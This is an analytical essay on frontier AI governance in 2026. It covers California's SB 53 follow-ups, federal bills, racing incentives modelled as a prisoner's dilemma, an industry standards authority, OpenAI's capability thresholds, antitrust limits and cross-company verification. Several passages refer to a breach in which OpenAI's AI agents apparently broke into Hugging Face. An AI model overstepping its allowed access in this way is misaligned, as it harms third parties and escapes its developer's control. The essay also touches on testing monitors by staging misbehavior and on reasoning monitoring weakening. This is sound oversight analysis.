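*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of November 10 by Ziosi and twelve co-writers, advises California on these choices. It sees SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government checks their claims. It counts the level of detail in frameworks among the early decisions that will shape how well the law works. It also advises the state to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One writer has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

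Eight days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further-reaching recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts, which are not yet law. Under them, the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and have a verified way to shut their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

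Under these proposals, California would set standards itself instead of enforcing the promises companies choose to make. This would largely answer the objection about vague texts, because a company could no longer decide how little to promise. But the state would need people who can judge a training run, and an emergency order helps only if officials learn of the emergency in time. California has begun to prepare by passing two laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

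The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an earlier bipartisan draft in Congress that also contained rules for frontier models. By December 4, there were three major proposals in Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

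| Proposal | Main feature | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator that can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Release comes after the riskiest tests |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against others; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

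The SAFE AI Act would do the most to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face breach. A developer would be liable for what its agents did to another company even if its framework did not cover the test, so it would have a reason to contain them however it had worded the framework. Evaluators inside the company might also notice a problem that outsiders would learn of only after an attack. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and on November 19 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

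## Rules shared by competing companies

With no federal law in place, the leading US developers have started trying to agree on safety rules among themselves, mainly because none of them wants to slow down alone. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior employees of several of these companies signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development.

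### Why one company's framework may not be enough

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that needs three more months of safety work. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits and its share of any harm.

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A goes ahead** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

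Companies A and B each get 6 if both wait and 3 if both go ahead. If only one goes ahead, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each company therefore does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and get 3 instead of 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A's own safety framework doesn't solve it. If A has promised to wait and B has not, A has a strong reason to rewrite the promise or to use a clause that releases A from it when rivals are careless.

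Waiting becomes better for each company, whatever the other does, if the penalty for going ahead takes away more than 2 points on average. If the chance of being caught is 50 percent, the penalty has to be more than 4 points.

Verification can help even without a penalty. Suppose each company is willing to wait as long as the other does, and has a chance *q* of noticing a breach early enough to go ahead too. A company that breaks the agreement gets 3 if the other notices in time and 8 if it does not, or 8 − 5*q* on average. That is less than the 6 it gets when both wait if *q* is above 40 percent. Some trust is still necessary, because a company that waits may notice the other's breach too late. Waiting is the better choice if the chance that the other company will keep its word is above (2 − 2*q*) / (3*q*). This is two in three when *q* is 50 percent and one in six when *q* is 80 percent.

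The table doesn't fit every company. A company that thinks the danger is small may prefer that everyone go ahead, and verification won't persuade it to wait. A company that is worried enough will wait alone, as OpenAI did in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost." Shared rules matter most to companies between these extremes, which think waiting is worthwhile only if their rivals wait too.

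### The Seoul commitments

The widest agreement so far is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

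METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Only six of them set conditions for halting both release and development. The eight signatories without a published framework faced no penalty, and neither did the six whose frameworks left out part of the promise. Each company also chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the job of checking them.

The commitments probably had some effect, since nine of the twelve companies published their first framework after the summit. But a company gives up little by publishing a document compared with delaying a model. The commitments included no verification or penalty, so they barely changed the choice in the table.

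### The proposals of September 2026

OpenAI had suggested shared limits well before 2026, but no agreement followed. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) raised the idea that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. The company also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for shared safety principles and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics".

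The Hugging Face breach made the idea of shared rules more urgent. In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution", and wanted developers to adopt common triggers for slowing down. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped for a slowdown, and that OpenAI estimated its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. On September 9, Lehane called for shared "safety bars" to determine when and how development should slow or stop.

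On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Altman made a more specific suggestion two days later. 李 reports in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* that Altman wrote that OpenAI had begun preparing safety cases before reinforcement learning runs it expected to make its models much more capable. Altman hoped other frontier companies would do something similar and agree on standards for misalignment, monitoring and security. He described "pacing" as going slower than the technology allows, not as stopping. A company can prepare safety cases without waiting for others, which makes them a good place to start. However, competitors would have little reason to trust a safety case that no one outside the company had read.

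OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, proposed a mechanism for making national and international standards compatible, along with common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead this work, including on standards for AI that improves itself. The next day, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI.

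### The planned standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis, who proposed in July that the United States set up a mostly industry-funded organization to test the most powerful models before release.

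The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves before the government did more.

By September 24, they planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its planned work has four parts:

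- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release;
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The third item could make the Seoul commitments much more useful, because if companies agreed on what a vague promise meant, outsiders could tell who had broken it. But the working group had not decided who could join, whether the authority would test models itself, or how it would divide the testing with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The authority's standards would be voluntary, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

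The companies' model is FINRA, the private organization that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and those that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA's rules and decisions. An AI authority with voluntary standards and no federal supervisor would resemble FINRA in its funding and committee membership, but would lack most of what makes brokers follow FINRA's rules.

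The three companies do not seem to have launched the authority or published a charter or member list by early December, though their own target is early 2027. There is still reason for caution because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum with similar aims. Someone who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about risk by creating a new institution.

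### OpenAI's proposal of November 30

Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal is more ambitious because it would limit how capable models may become. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Under their plan, companies would agree on capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

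One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives the four words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

Perplexity would be useful in a shared rule because a developer can calculate it during pretraining, before the model has learned to use tools, and because models are unlikely to outgrow it as they outgrow a fixed set of tasks. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text, and the scores OpenAI published in November measure how well its models predict OpenAI's own code. A neutral organization would need to keep a test text that no company had trained on. Perplexity is also a poor measure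 of gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes using other tests as well, and an agreement would have to specify them. Otherwise, a company could stay within the perplexity limit and make its gains after pretraining.

Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible first check because a developer can test its monitoring by staging misbehavior and counting how much it misses. Companies could also reach this threshold soon. Pachocki has warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective, so OpenAI might be among the first companies that had to stop.

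The proposal answers few of the questions that a safety framework has to settle.

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| What do developers test? | Perplexity, other unnamed tests, and whether people can monitor the model |
| When do they test? | At successive thresholds, with no figure for the first |
| What result triggers what response? | No going further without adequate safeguards, with no standard for "adequate" |
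| Who decides? | Society decides how far AI may exceed people; nobody named to approve a step |
| Who can check? | Nobody named |
| What happens after a breach? | Nothing specified |

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, replied that OpenAI's proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is accurate for now, since the text would not require any developer to change its plans. It may be unfair to the idea, because a numerical threshold and an independent reviewer would put the burden of proof on the company that wanted to continue. OpenAI calls the proposal a starting point, and the gaps are understandable in a first version. The flexible limits are a more lasting problem, because companies that wanted to move faster could decide that safety methods had improved enough, unless somebody else had to agree.

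### Competition law

Under US antitrust law, an agreement between competitors to delay better products may be illegal. On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies' leaders made such an agreement, largely through their public statements of September 12, and that a slowdown gives subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Three executives publicly agreeing with a competitor's essay is fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, and a signed agreement with dates and limits would be much stronger.

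The companies could not count on safety as a defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous, cheaply designed structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition was unreasonable.

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. He is probably right about common test methods, incident reports and qualifications for auditors, because these leave each company free to choose its own pace. A common delay, or a penalty for a company that launches early, carries much more legal risk, but these measures would do the most to change companies' incentives.

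An exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid the problem, because companies would not have to agree on anything. Until such a law exists, the safest shared rules are about evidence. For example, companies could agree on what a safety case must contain and who may review it, and each could decide separately not to train without a safety case.

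### Checking a competitor

In the payoff example, an agreement without penalties fails unless each company has at least a 40 percent chance of noticing a breach in time. Competitors see a public release immediately, but they may never learn of a training run or a model kept for internal use. Even OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents.

Companies will not open their systems to their rivals, and sharing technical plans could create new antitrust problems. They could instead let an independent organization inspect each company and report only whether that company had kept the rules. METR already has some access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one evaluator could in principle check both. The evaluator would need equal access to each company and the right to report a breach without the company's permission, and METR seems to have neither under its current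 terms.

An agreement could start with facts that reveal little about a company's methods: when a run began, how much computing power it used, and whether an outsider approved the safety case beforehand. It also needs a procedure for disputed findings. If an evaluator checks two companies every month and wrongly reports a breach in 2 percent of checks, the chance of at least one false report in a year is 38 percent. A company should therefore have to wait for a quick second inspection before treating the agreement as broken.

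### Companies outside the agreement

Three US companies cannot bind other developers to shared rules. The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, although the standards could cover their models later. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to get closer to today's frontier. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading US ones. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments, but none of the twelve published frameworks is from China.

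An agreement can be useful even though outsiders limit how long it can last. Suppose the members are six months ahead and outsiders keep their present pace. Outsiders will catch up in six months if the members stop completely, twelve months if they continue at half speed, and two years if they continue at three-quarters speed. The catch-up time is the lead divided by the fraction by which the members slow down. It may be longer if outsiders learn from the members' releases, or shorter if the members' researchers leave to join outsiders.

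The leading companies could slow down moderately now and use the time to persuade others to join. Altman has acknowledged that global coordination would need governments. The US government is a doubtful partner for now, since the Trump administration wants American developers to outpace their Chinese competitors. A shared framework should at least set a date for reviewing the progress of companies outside it, so that members do not each decide privately that the agreement no longer makes sense.

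### Incumbents who write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. The planned authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so its founders could set the threshold at the point where a smaller competitor starts to threaten them.

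Lehane answers that frontier requirements should apply only to a handful of well-resourced developers, not to start-ups or researchers working far from the frontier. If the first round covers only the leaders, they will also bear most of the initial cost. Cohere has its own interest in the dispute because its framework has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting. Gomez's question about who gets to take part remains open.

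Incumbents could also write rules that are too weak. If a standard required only what the founders already do, they would not have to change anything, and they could point to their certificates when legislators proposed something stricter. Giving outsiders votes on the governing board and publishing draft standards for comment would make both abuses harder. Government oversight would probably help more, and the three companies asked for it. Lehane has written that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. The founders could make this position more credible by agreeing in the authority's charter to supervision by a federal regulator if Congress creates one.
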